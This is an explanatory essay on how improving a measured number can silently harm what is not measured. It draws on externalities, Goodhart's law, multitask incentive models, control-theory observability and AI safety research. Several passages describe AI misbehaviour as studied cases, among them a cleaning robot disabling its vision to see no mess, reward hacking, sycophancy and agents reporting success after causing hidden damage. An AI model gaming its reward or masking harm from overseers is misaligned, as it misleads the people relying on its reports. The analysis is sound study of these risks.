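# How Improving a Measured Objective Can Silently Harm What Is Not Measured

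## The measured signal, its boundary and what lies outside

Companies, public bodies and AI systems mostly work towards numbers, such as a department's budget, a quarterly profit, a test score or the reward an AI model receives in training. Each number reflects only some of the consequences of their actions, so it can improve while something it leaves out gets worse. Economists, management scholars and AI researchers have described versions of this problem under names such as externalities, Goodhart's law and negative side effects.

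Department A of a company is responsible for servicing a machine that department B uses. This year A skips a service that costs 100. Next year the machine breaks down, and B pays for the repair.

| | If the repair costs 160 | If the repair costs 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Department A, this year | +100 | +100 |
| Department B, next year | −160 | −70 |
| The company as a whole | −60 | +30 |

A's line is the same in both columns, so a head office that looks only at A's spending will praise A's manager equally whether the manager has lost the company 60 or saved it 30.

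This example helps define several terms. A *policy* is the rule or habit by which a person, organisation or AI system chooses its actions, such as A's habit of skipping services. The *measured signal* is the number that others use to judge, reward or train the policy, in this case A's spending this year. The *measurement boundary* separates the effects that enter the signal from those that do not. Here it excludes spending outside A's department and spending after the current year. Either exclusion would be enough to keep the repair out of the signal, which would still omit it if A paid after the year's figures had closed, or if B paid in the same year. Boundaries also depend on what people record. If the machine never breaks down but makes slightly worse parts, and nobody logs their quality, the damage appears in no account. An *outside variable* is something people care about that lies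 beyond the boundary, such as the condition of the machine or B's budget.

A *cost transfer* happens when a cost leaves the measured account and falls on another party or a later period, as it does in both columns. A *net loss* is a cost transfer in which the harm outside the boundary exceeds the gain inside it, which here means any repair above 100. Timing shifts that threshold slightly. At 5% interest, a repair of 103 next year costs about 98 in today's money, so it is a small loss before discounting and a small gain after. A could fully compensate B in the 70 column and still keep 30, but A's saving is too small to do so in the 160 column.

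*Silent harm* is a worsening of an outside variable that does not show in the measured signal during the period in which others judge the policy. Both columns also contain silent harm, since B is worse off either way. The harm is silent only relative to a particular signal and period. B's manager will notice the repair bill, but it arrives a year late and in B's accounts, with nothing to connect it to A's decision.

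Can a policy raise its measured signal while an outside variable worsens, with nothing in the signal to show it? If so, how often does this happen, and how much harm does it do? The arithmetic in the ledger shows that it can happen. Its frequency and harm have to be established with evidence, because we can just as easily imagine a third column in which A's line is again +100 but the service was unnecessary, the machine keeps running, and A has found a real saving.

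### Falsified numbers, accepted trade-offs and accidents

Department A did spend 100 less, so its number is true and an auditor would find nothing to correct. In a falsified measurement, by contrast, someone changes the number without the change in the world that it is supposed to reflect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the pure case "metric manipulation" and gives the example of a teacher who alters test scores. This makes the scores useless as a guide to learning and adds nothing to anyone's learning. One way to tell the two cases apart is to correct the record and see whether the gain remains. The teacher's gain would disappear, but A's 100 would remain, so stricter auditing of A's books would not help B.

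*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The paper calls this "reward hacking". Or the robot might actually clean the office but knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, which the paper calls a "negative side effect".

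An accepted trade-off is harder to distinguish from silent harm, because the ledger can look identical. A company short of cash this year might skip the service knowing that a repair of 160 will follow. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described rewarding one kind of behaviour while hoping for another as a "folly". Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do so. (Their A and B are behaviours, not the two departments above.) A neglected outside variable therefore does not prove that anyone overlooked it. But the neglect is a trade-off only if somebody knew roughly what the outside cost would be and had authority over both sides of the boundary. A's manager, deciding alone, doesn't have that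 authority. A head office that expected a repair of 70 and got one of 160 had accepted only the smaller cost.

Other harm is plain accident, such as lightning destroying the machine, which has nothing to do with A's policy. Harm is related to the policy if the outside variable would have been better under another policy, and judging this often means comparing rates. Suppose that 10 in every 100 serviced machines break down in a year, and 30 in every 100 unserviced ones. Skipping the service then accounts for 20 of the 30 breakdowns, though nobody can identify which 20. Amodei and colleagues use "accident" more broadly, for any unintended harm from a badly designed machine-learning system, including harm that follows directly from the wrong objective. They would call a vase broken by a robot in a hurry an accident, even though it is related to what the designers rewarded.

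### Why nobody has to intend the harm

A's manager may not know that B pays for repairs. The pattern can spread even if nobody in the company is careless about B's interests. If head office promotes the managers with the lowest spending, it will promote some who skipped the service by oversight, and they will take their habits to larger departments.

*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) examines how ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals can lead optimization to harm what it does not measure. In its example, a company assigns time slots for the water cooler to cut waiting. The slots reduce waiting, but they also reduce chance conversations at the cooler and some of the collaboration that came from them, which nobody had thought to include in the calculation.

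An AI system has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If the objective ignores a variable, even a tiny gain in the objective justifies any change to that variable.

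How often is "often"? A post on the Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true when the target is an ordinary value. An AI that must make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the whole industry. One that must make 15, when efficient methods already yield 15, seems to have no need to. The post then finds a catch. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and suppose that chance events disturb production. The expected score is

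−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Sensible production methods reduce the second term to zero. The first term, the variance, still rewards ever tighter control over suppliers, interruptions and anything else that might move v away from 15. How much this matters surely depends on how much control is possible. For a department with ordinary means, the first half of the argument seems more useful. A manager who only has to stay under a budget, and is already under it, has little reason to skip the service. This changes with *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and for how long a person or training process pushes a policy to raise its signal.

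### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version concerns harm to other people. In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou compared an investment's private net product, which is what it yields to the investor, with its social net product, which also includes its effects on everyone else. Factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and makes townspeople spend more on washing and artificial light, but the factory pays for none of this. Motor cars wear out the roads. Economists now call such effects externalities, and *Anatomy of Market Failure I* traces the approach back to Alfred Marshall's "external economies". Externalities can also be benefits, as in Pigou's example of a lamp at a private door that also lights the street.

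Pigou's closest case to the two departments is a farm tenant whose lease is about to end. He observed that such a tenant often takes so much out of the land that its yield falls markedly for some years afterwards. The tenant's accounts end with the lease, so they leave out this later loss. Pigou also reported a case from Ireland in which the measurement itself contributed to the problem. Courts there set fair rents, and when a rent came up for revision in the fifteenth year, they very often based it on what the farm had produced that year rather than what the land could produce. After two brothers divided a farm into shares of equal value, the good farmer got a rent reduction of 7½ per cent and the bad one 17½ per cent.

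Pigou also warned against counting every loss to an outsider as a loss to society. When a better machine cuts the price of a product, the owners of old machines lose, but buyers gain at least as much from the lower price. In this report's terms, that is a cost transfer without a net loss. The existence of an externality also does not by itself settle who should pay for it. Coase (1960) said most economists had concluded from Pigou's kind of analysis that the factory owner should be liable for the smoke, and he disputed that conclusion in *The Problem of Social Cost*.

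Unlike silent harm, an externality can be easy to see, as factory smoke is. Pigou's criterion was whether anyone pays or receives compensation, regardless of whether the damage is visible.

Measurement became central to the subject in the 1970s. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. Goodhart later wrote, in an account reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. He described his law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it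 for control, as a "humorous, throwaway line" at a conference in Sydney. FORRT's open-science glossary entry, *Goodhart’s Law*, traces the version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart's law is about the relationship between a measure and a goal breaking down. In the ledger, A's spending figure still measures A's spending as well as it ever did, so the law applies only if head office was using that figure as a guide to the company's total costs. Even then, the result may be disappointing without being harmful, because silent harm requires something people care about to get worse. In the simplest case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing whatever scores highest selects partly for lucky noise, so the goal comes out lower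 than the metric suggests, but still higher on average than it would have been without the selection.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came closer to this. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noting the problem independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it tends to distort the process it was meant to monitor. The law therefore allows for real damage as well as falsified numbers. Campbell's examples included police departments under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solve. Some departments recorded complaints only after solving them. Burglars caught in the act also got lighter sentences for confessing to old unsolved burglaries, so the pressure on the number changed how courts punished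 people.

AI researchers approached the problem as one of design. Amodei and colleagues observed that a designer can always penalise a robot for breaking a particular vase but may be unable to list everything else it could damage. They described side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, which are what people really want to avoid. They also argued that side effects are probably bad on average, because the existing state of a room or a city may already reflect people's preferences, so a change that nobody chose is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) later proved theorems about when an incomplete objective must lead to a loss.

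Before that, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had turned the idea into a small test. An agent moves through a grid containing a box, as in the puzzle game Sokoban, and earns reward only for reaching a goal. The researchers keep a separate performance score, which equals the reward minus 5 if the agent leaves the box against a continuous wall and minus 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, because the agent cannot undo either move. The reward is the measured signal, and the position of the box is the outside variable. An agent can therefore earn full reward and still get a low performance score, which the researchers can see because they wrote that score themselves.

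## Why effort moves away from what is not measured

The box puzzle shows that an agent can earn full reward while doing damage, but it doesn't explain why an agent would tend to do so. For people at work, economists' explanation is that time and attention are limited, so rewarding one task often takes effort away from others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and later work in economics and AI has drawn on their model. In their terms, the "principal" sets the pay and the "agent" does the work.

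### One worker, two tasks

In one of their examples, a production worker makes parts and also looks after the machine. Suppose the employer can count the parts but cannot see how well the worker treats the machine.

Let t₁ be the worker's effort on parts and t₂ the effort on care. The work costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer. The employer observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random variation, and pays a wage of αx + β. Here α is the bonus per part and β is fixed pay.

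The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of effort on parts and on care, then

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus, so the worker still gives the machine some care.

Now suppose the employer raises α, so the worker puts more effort into parts. If the two tasks compete for the worker's time, each extra unit of effort on parts makes care more burdensome by an amount C₁₂. Care also becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, at a rate C₂₂. To keep C₂ at zero, the worker has to cut care by C₁₂/C₂₂ for every extra unit of effort on parts.

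The best bonus maximises the joint surplus of employer and worker, B − C − ½rσ²α². The last term is the cost of making a cautious worker bear risk, with r for the worker's dislike of risk and σ² for the variance of ε. Fixed pay drops out because it only divides the surplus between the two. The solution is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on parts, B₂ is the value of one more unit of effort on care, and C₁₁ is the rate at which making parts becomes more burdensome. The numerator is the value of an extra part minus the value of the care the worker gives up to make it. If care is valuable enough, the numerator is negative, and the employer should not pay for parts at all, even if the count of parts is perfectly accurate.

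As an example with invented numbers, suppose the worker's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), and ignore risk. The two conditions then give t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3. A unit of effort on parts is worth 3 to the employer. The last two columns show the change in joint surplus compared with paying no bonus.

| Bonus | Effort on parts | Effort on care | Extra cost to the worker | If a unit of care is worth 2 | If a unit of care is worth 8 |
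|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | +2 | −10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 | −8 | −32 |

If the employer cared only about parts, the best bonus would be 3, the full value of a part. When care is worth 2, the best bonus is 2, so some bonus helps but a strong one lowers welfare. When care is worth 8, the best bonus is −1, which means the employer would do better to pay the worker to make fewer parts. In practice the worker could probably collect that payment by slowing down or hiding parts, so the employer would settle for no bonus. The worker is not slacking in any of these cases, since total effort rises from 8 to 12 and the output of parts triples as the bonus grows.

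Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, in which the best contract contains no bonus at all. Their example is home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their model, the builder finds an hour of work equally tiring whether it goes on speed or on courtesy, advice and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure. For a fixed fee, the builder will work a certain number of hours and is happy to divide them as the homeowner likes. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour on speed pays more than an hour on detail, so all the hours go to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind risk.

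Both assumptions are strong. In the machine example, where the worker finds it increasingly tiresome to do only one thing, a small bonus still helps if care is worth 2. In less extreme cases, the right bonus for a measured task still depends on what else the agent should be doing and whether anyone can measure that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar argument about who owns the machine. A worker who owns it bears any loss in its value, so he has reason to look after it even when the employer strongly rewards output. A worker who uses the employer's machine should get weak incentives or none. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and so kept at least 90% of each extra dollar, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which examines the contracts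 of car-dealership managers, found that firms appear to base the main bonus on the least distorted, risky and manipulable measure available, and to use other measures to balance the incentives it creates. This is evidence about how firms write contracts, so it supports the model only indirectly. It also suggests that many employers anticipate the problem, in which case the harm will be rarer than a naive reading of the model implies.

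Removing a bonus for high test scores does not remove all the pressure to raise them. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) point out that teachers may teach to the test even if no pay depends directly on the scores, because good scores can suggest that a teacher is talented and lead to later raises.

### The angle between signal and value

In the machine example, the measured signal ignores care completely. Most signals instead reflect some valuable actions too much and others too little. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts based on something other than the principal's real objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even when the agent does not mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later reduced the quality of a measure to two properties, distortion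 and risk.

Distortion has a simple geometry, which Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works out for two actions, a₁ and a₂. Leaving out chance, the value to the principal is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measured signal is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The actions cost the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂². An agent who earns b for each unit of the signal will choose a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The best b is then

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ.

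The vector f = (f₁, f₂) points in the direction that raises value fastest, and g = (g₁, g₂) points in the direction that raises the signal fastest. Their lengths are |f| and |g|, and the angle between them is θ. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that a risk-neutral agent will reach a share cos²θ of the best possible surplus. This share falls from 100% at 0° to zero at 90°, and beyond 90° any reward for the signal does harm.

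Suppose the manager of Department A from the ledger can cut spending either by finding real savings (a₁) or by skipping services (a₂). If we count money in hundreds, each unit of either action lowers A's spending by 1, so g = (1, 1). A real saving is worth 1 to the company. A skipped service is worth 1 minus the cost of the repair, so it is worth 0.3 if the repair costs 70 and −0.6 if the repair costs 160.

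| Cost of the repair | f | Angle | Share of the best surplus | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | (1, 0.3) | 28° | 78% | 0.65 |
| 160 | (1, −0.6) | 76° | 6% | 0.2 |

When the repair costs 160, any bonus above 0.4 leaves the company and the manager jointly worse off than no bonus would. If the repair cost more than 200, the angle would exceed 90°. For a given bonus, A's spending would be the same whatever the repair cost, because g does not change.

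Gibbons warns against judging a measure by how closely it has tracked the goal in the past. A division's accounting earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. Paying the division's manager for earnings would still encourage neglect of the long run, which affects the share price but not this year's earnings. The correlation comes from chance events that the manager doesn't control, whereas the angle depends on how the manager's own actions affect the measure and the goal.

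The angle has limits as a practical measure. Gibbons notes that his model excludes tasks that compete for the agent's attention, the mechanism in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Budde gives an example in which only one task is valuable but the signal reflects both equally. The angle is 45°, so the agent should reach half of the best surplus, but the agent reaches three quarters when doing either task makes the other easier. Schnedler (2006) proves in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off* that a perfectly aligned measure is certain to outperform an equally responsive but misaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and have no effect on each other. To predict what a measure will do, we need to know how difficult each task is for the agent and how the tasks affect each other, as well as what the signal includes.

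### How far neglected attributes can fall

In these models, someone sets the bonus and can keep it small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens if an AI system optimizes an incomplete objective as much as possible.

In the model, the world has L attributes, such as a website's revenue or the variety of its content. A person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and lowering one attribute always makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes. The robot gradually changes the world within the constraint until the objective reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

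Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose instead that an unmeasured attribute ended above its lowest value. The robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and allow the robot to raise a measured attribute. This would increase the objective, which rises with the measured attribute and does not depend on the unmeasured one. The state was therefore not final, which contradicts the assumption.

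This gives precise conditions for Russell's remark about extreme values, though an attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. Theorem 2 addresses how far utility can fall. It requires compactness, which means that for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, for any utility level u, any incomplete objective that rises with each attribute it covers, and any attribute it leaves out, there is a threshold such that if the neglected attribute's floor lies below it, full optimisation brings utility down to u or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails.

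The main step resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the states with utility of at least u, there is one with the highest score on the robot's objective. If the neglected attribute can still fall in that state, the robot can trade some of it away for a higher score. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore pass the highest score possible with utility of at least u, and from then on utility must be below u.

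The paper's abstract uses the phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility", but a lower utility u may require a lower floor. For example, a machine cannot get much worse than broken, so a company that neglects it faces a limited loss, at least from the machine itself.

An example based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute setup shows both the reversal and the limit. The attributes of a content-recommendation system are advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the sum of the squares of the attributes cannot exceed 100. Suppose that each attribute has a floor of 0 and the objective is A + B. The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and always keeps A equal to B, C equal to D, and the sum of the squares at 100. The starting point and this symmetric path are only illustrative.

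| A, B, C, D | Measured sum, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured sum rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because C and D start out high and giving up a little of them allows a large gain in A and B. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and after that each unit of C and D given up adds less and less to A and B. In the last step, the system gains about 0.14 on its objective and loses 2 units of diversity and well-being. Most of the measured gain came earlier, while utility was also rising.

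Utility ends 1.9 below where it started, and it would stay there however long the system went on optimising. Removing the floors would not change this, because negative values also have positive squares and so would use up budget. Raising the floors for C and D to 1 would make the path end at (7, 7, 1, 1) with a utility of 16, the same as at the start, and raising them to 2 would produce a gain. The result also depends on the starting point. Utility falls from the first step if the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), while a system that starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, ends far better off even though C and D fall to zero.

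### Is distortion inevitable for AI systems?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems and conclude that some distortion is unavoidable. They use "reward hacking" more broadly than Amodei and colleagues did, to include neglecting any quality the evaluation misses.

The argument rests on five axioms. First, the quality of an AI system's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. Second, the evaluation measures only some of these dimensions. Third, training makes the system respond to the evaluation. Fourth, the system's effort is limited. Fifth, when a system can use several tools, some pairs of tools interact, and each such pair adds a new dimension of quality, such as whether the system correctly passes one tool's output to the other.

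Let w be a dimension's true value to the designer, r its weight in the evaluation, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the system is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's goals, which it has partly absorbed. The system then divides its effort as if a measured dimension had a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one a weight of only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang's distortion index is this weight divided by w. Every unmeasured dimension has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible value, and they prove that it gets less effort than would be ideal. They give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. If human raters cannot easily tell a wrong but pleasing answer from a correct but unwelcome one, the evaluation will give too much weight to pleasing the user. Designers can often calculate the evaluation's weights from the reward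 model, the program that scores outputs during training, so they could compute the index before releasing a system.

The claim that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort seems solid within the model. It doesn't depend on symmetric production, the assumption that effort improves every dimension at the same rate, as long as each dimension gets some effort. If an unmeasured dimension lost no effort, every measured one would have to gain some, and the total would exceed the budget.

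The predictions from the index are weaker. Wang and Huang acknowledge that its ranking of dimensions can fail if production is not symmetric. They also state that, with symmetric production, a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort. This is not always true. Take three equally valuable dimensions with w = 1, let λ be ½, and let quality in each be the square root of effort. If the evaluation covers the first two with weights of 9 and 1.2, the indices are 5, 1.1 and 0.5. The evaluation overvalues the second dimension, but it overvalues the first far more. Since effort is proportional to the square of the index, the second dimension gets less than 5% of the effort, when a third would be ideal.

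"Too little" here also means less than the ideal, which doesn't imply a decline. In the same example, doubling the system's total effort doubles the effort on every dimension, including the unmeasured one. A more capable system could therefore neglect a quality relative to the others and still deliver more of it than its predecessor did, which would be a missed opportunity rather than silent harm.

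A single score does not have to be a bad one either. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator who reduces a whole task to one number controls only one dimension out of many, but one number can in principle reflect every dimension. If it rose with each dimension in proportion to that dimension's true value, Baker's angle would be zero and there would be no distortion. Real scores rarely come close to this, because they leave out some dimensions or misweigh others.

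Wang and Huang's most striking claim is that as agents (AI systems that act by using tools) are given more tools, evaluation tends to cover a smaller share of the dimensions of their quality. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They think spending will almost always grow more slowly than that, because developers can add a tool cheaply but would have to test it against all the others.

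This assumes that the same fraction of tool pairs interact however many tools there are. If each tool instead interacts with about four others, 100 tools create only about 200 interacting pairs, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up. Measurement would have to show which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer is probably different for a coding agent and an office assistant.

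Even if coverage does collapse, the loss need not grow without bound, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim. In their model, a system whose work nobody evaluated would follow only the designer's goals, as far as it had absorbed them, and would divide its effort ideally. Consider an evaluation that covers one dimension out of N, where λ = ½, all true weights and the evaluation's weight are 1, and quality is again the square root of effort. The loss compared with the ideal is about 5% when N is 2 and 0.5% when N is 100. If the evaluation's weight on the measured dimension instead grows in proportion to N, the loss rises from 11% to 80%. The result therefore depends on how hard training pushes the few things that evaluators do measure, which the fall in coverage does not determine. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they sensibly propose giving the same model more and more tools and checking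 its work on qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

### When the harm does not follow

An unmeasured task can be safe when doing either task makes the other easier, which is the case of a negative C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. Suppose that a worker who makes more parts gets to know the machine better and finds it easier to look after. If we change the sign of the interaction in the earlier example, and adjust the worker's liking for work so that both efforts again start at 4, care becomes t₂ = 4 + 2α/3. A bonus of α = 3 now raises care from 4 to 6, where before it cut care to 2. The machine can also be safe if neglecting it would reduce the number of parts while the employer is still counting them, because the count then reflects the machine's condition.

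Slack also protects unmeasured attributes for a while. In the four-attribute example, a system that starts at (1, 1, 1, 1) can raise A and B to 7 without touching C (diversity) or D (well-being), and utility goes from 4 to 16. The constraint then binds, and any further gain in A or B has to come from reducing C or D. An office with idle staff can likewise take on a new target at first without dropping old work. This assumes that the system wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that, without this assumption, a robot indifferent to an attribute might destroy a great deal of it for a tiny gain, as when Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot breaks a vase to save a little time.

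If resources are tight, stopping early can still prevent the loss. The best place to stop in the example is (5, 5, 5, 5), but the measured sum keeps rising past that point. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise them. The argument is most convincing where nobody can check the neglected attributes. But a website that surveyed its users now and then could notice diversity falling faster than revenue was rising, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly updating the objective can, under certain conditions, keep utility rising.

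Finally, the agent may care about the outside variable for its own sake. In Wang and Huang's model, the distortion disappears as λ approaches zero. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, find that a firm may want a manager who cares more than the firm does about something it measures badly, such as environmental impact. The firm can then reward profit strongly and rely on the manager's own preferences to limit the neglect of what is badly measured. Under the same pay, a manager who shared the firm's priorities exactly would put too much effort into profit.

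Such an agent still responds to the bonus. Suppose the worker in the original machine example gets personal satisfaction worth 1.5 from each unit of care. With no bonus, this worker puts 6 units of effort into care. A bonus of 3 reduces that to 4. The machine still gets as much care as the original worker gave it without a bonus, but 2 units less than this worker would give it without one.

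## Why the harm can stay invisible

Head office could still discover that nobody is looking after a machine if the machine's condition affected the figures. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has an exact test for such effects. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*).

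### A perfect signal and a growing problem

Let x be a machine's weekly output, which is the measured signal, and let h be the corrosion inside the machine, which nobody measures. A controller, who could be a person or a program, chooses the effort u that goes into running it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

h(t+1) = 1.1·h(t) + x(t)

Here t is the week number, and a is the share of output that carries over to the next week without new effort. Corrosion spreads by 10% a week on its own, and running the machine adds more.

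If a is 0.9, an effort of 0.1 a week holds x at exactly 1. If h starts at zero, it equals 10(1.1ᵗ − 1) after t weeks, which is 1 after one week, 2.1 after two and about 15.9 after ten. Anyone who judges the controller by x sees perfect performance throughout.

Could a clever analyst recover h from that record? The rank test gives the answer. This week's reading is 1·x + 0·h. Next week's reading, after subtracting the known effort, is a·x + 0·h. The coefficients form two rows:

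(1, 0)

(a, 0)

The analyst needs two independent rows to recover two unknowns, but here the second row is a multiple of the first. The matrix therefore has rank 1, and h is unobservable. Waiting longer would not help, because Dahleh and colleagues show that if a variable stays hidden over as many readings as the system has variables, it stays hidden forever.

Now suppose that corrosion slows the machine a little:

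x(t+1) = a·x(t) − ε·h(t) + u(t)

The second row becomes (a, −ε), which is independent of the first however small ε is, as long as it is not zero. The rank is 2, and an analyst who knows the effort can calculate the corrosion exactly:

h(t) = (a·x(t) + u(t) − x(t+1)) / ε

If ε is 0.01 and the controller leaves the effort at 0.1, x falls to 0.55 by week 10, which would be easy to notice. But a controller judged by x has a strong incentive to increase the effort and keep x at 1.

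| Week | Signal x | Corrosion h | Effort u if ε = 0 | Effort u if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1 | 57.3 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The damage is now detectable, but only from the last column. A judge who sees x but not u still cannot detect it, because x can be equally flat whether h starts at 0 or at 50. An exercise in Dahleh and colleagues' lectures gives the general condition for a two-variable system with one signal. The outputs alone reveal the internal state only if effort takes more than one step to affect the signal. Here it takes one step, so the controller can cancel each dip before it appears in x.

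The controller doesn't need any information about corrosion. Suppose it raises the weekly effort by the amount that x has fallen short of 1. Over the ten weeks, x then stays within 3% of its target, while h still reaches about 15.8.

### Why the hidden variable keeps growing

Whether harm is invisible and whether it keeps growing are separate questions. If we replace 1.1 with 0.9, the original h is just as unobservable, but it levels off at 10. Engineers distinguish the two cases by looking at a system's zero dynamics, meaning what happens inside it while the controller holds the output at zero. With x at zero, the equation for corrosion is h(t+1) = 1.1·h(t). *Model Predictive Regulation* (2013) gives the stability test for systems that move in steps, which in this example requires the multiplier to be below 1 in absolute value. The multiplier is 1.1, so the zero dynamics are unstable. Even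 if the company stopped the machine after week 10, corrosion would grow from 15.9 to 41.3 over the next ten weeks.

*Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems* (2026) says that many control methods need stable zero dynamics, because these keep the internal states within bounds while the output follows its target. Without that stability, a controller can ruin the system while keeping the output on target. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) notes that in many practical examples with unstable zero dynamics, the internal states grow without bound under a standard method of controlling the output.

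*Nonminimum-Phase Zeros* (Hoagg and Bernstein, 2007) explains that a system with such a zero blocks a particular growing input, so the output can stay small even as that input grows. In one of the paper's examples, the input grows exponentially without limit while the output decays to zero. In the last column of the table, the effort likewise grows as exactly 0.1 × 1.1ᵗ while x never changes.

### Four sources of silence

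Harm can go unnoticed when it does not affect the measure, when it appears after the evaluation period, when someone else compensates for it, or when it is spread too thinly to detect.

The machine with ε = 0 is a case with no link, so better analysis of the existing figures cannot help, and somebody has to inspect the machine. AI agents that work in office software can face the same problem. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tests agents on World of Workflows, a set of 50 tasks in which the agent sees little more than whether an operation succeeded. Hidden business rules may change records in other tables, adjust permissions or set off side effects later. An agent can therefore report success after causing damage that neither it nor its user has seen.

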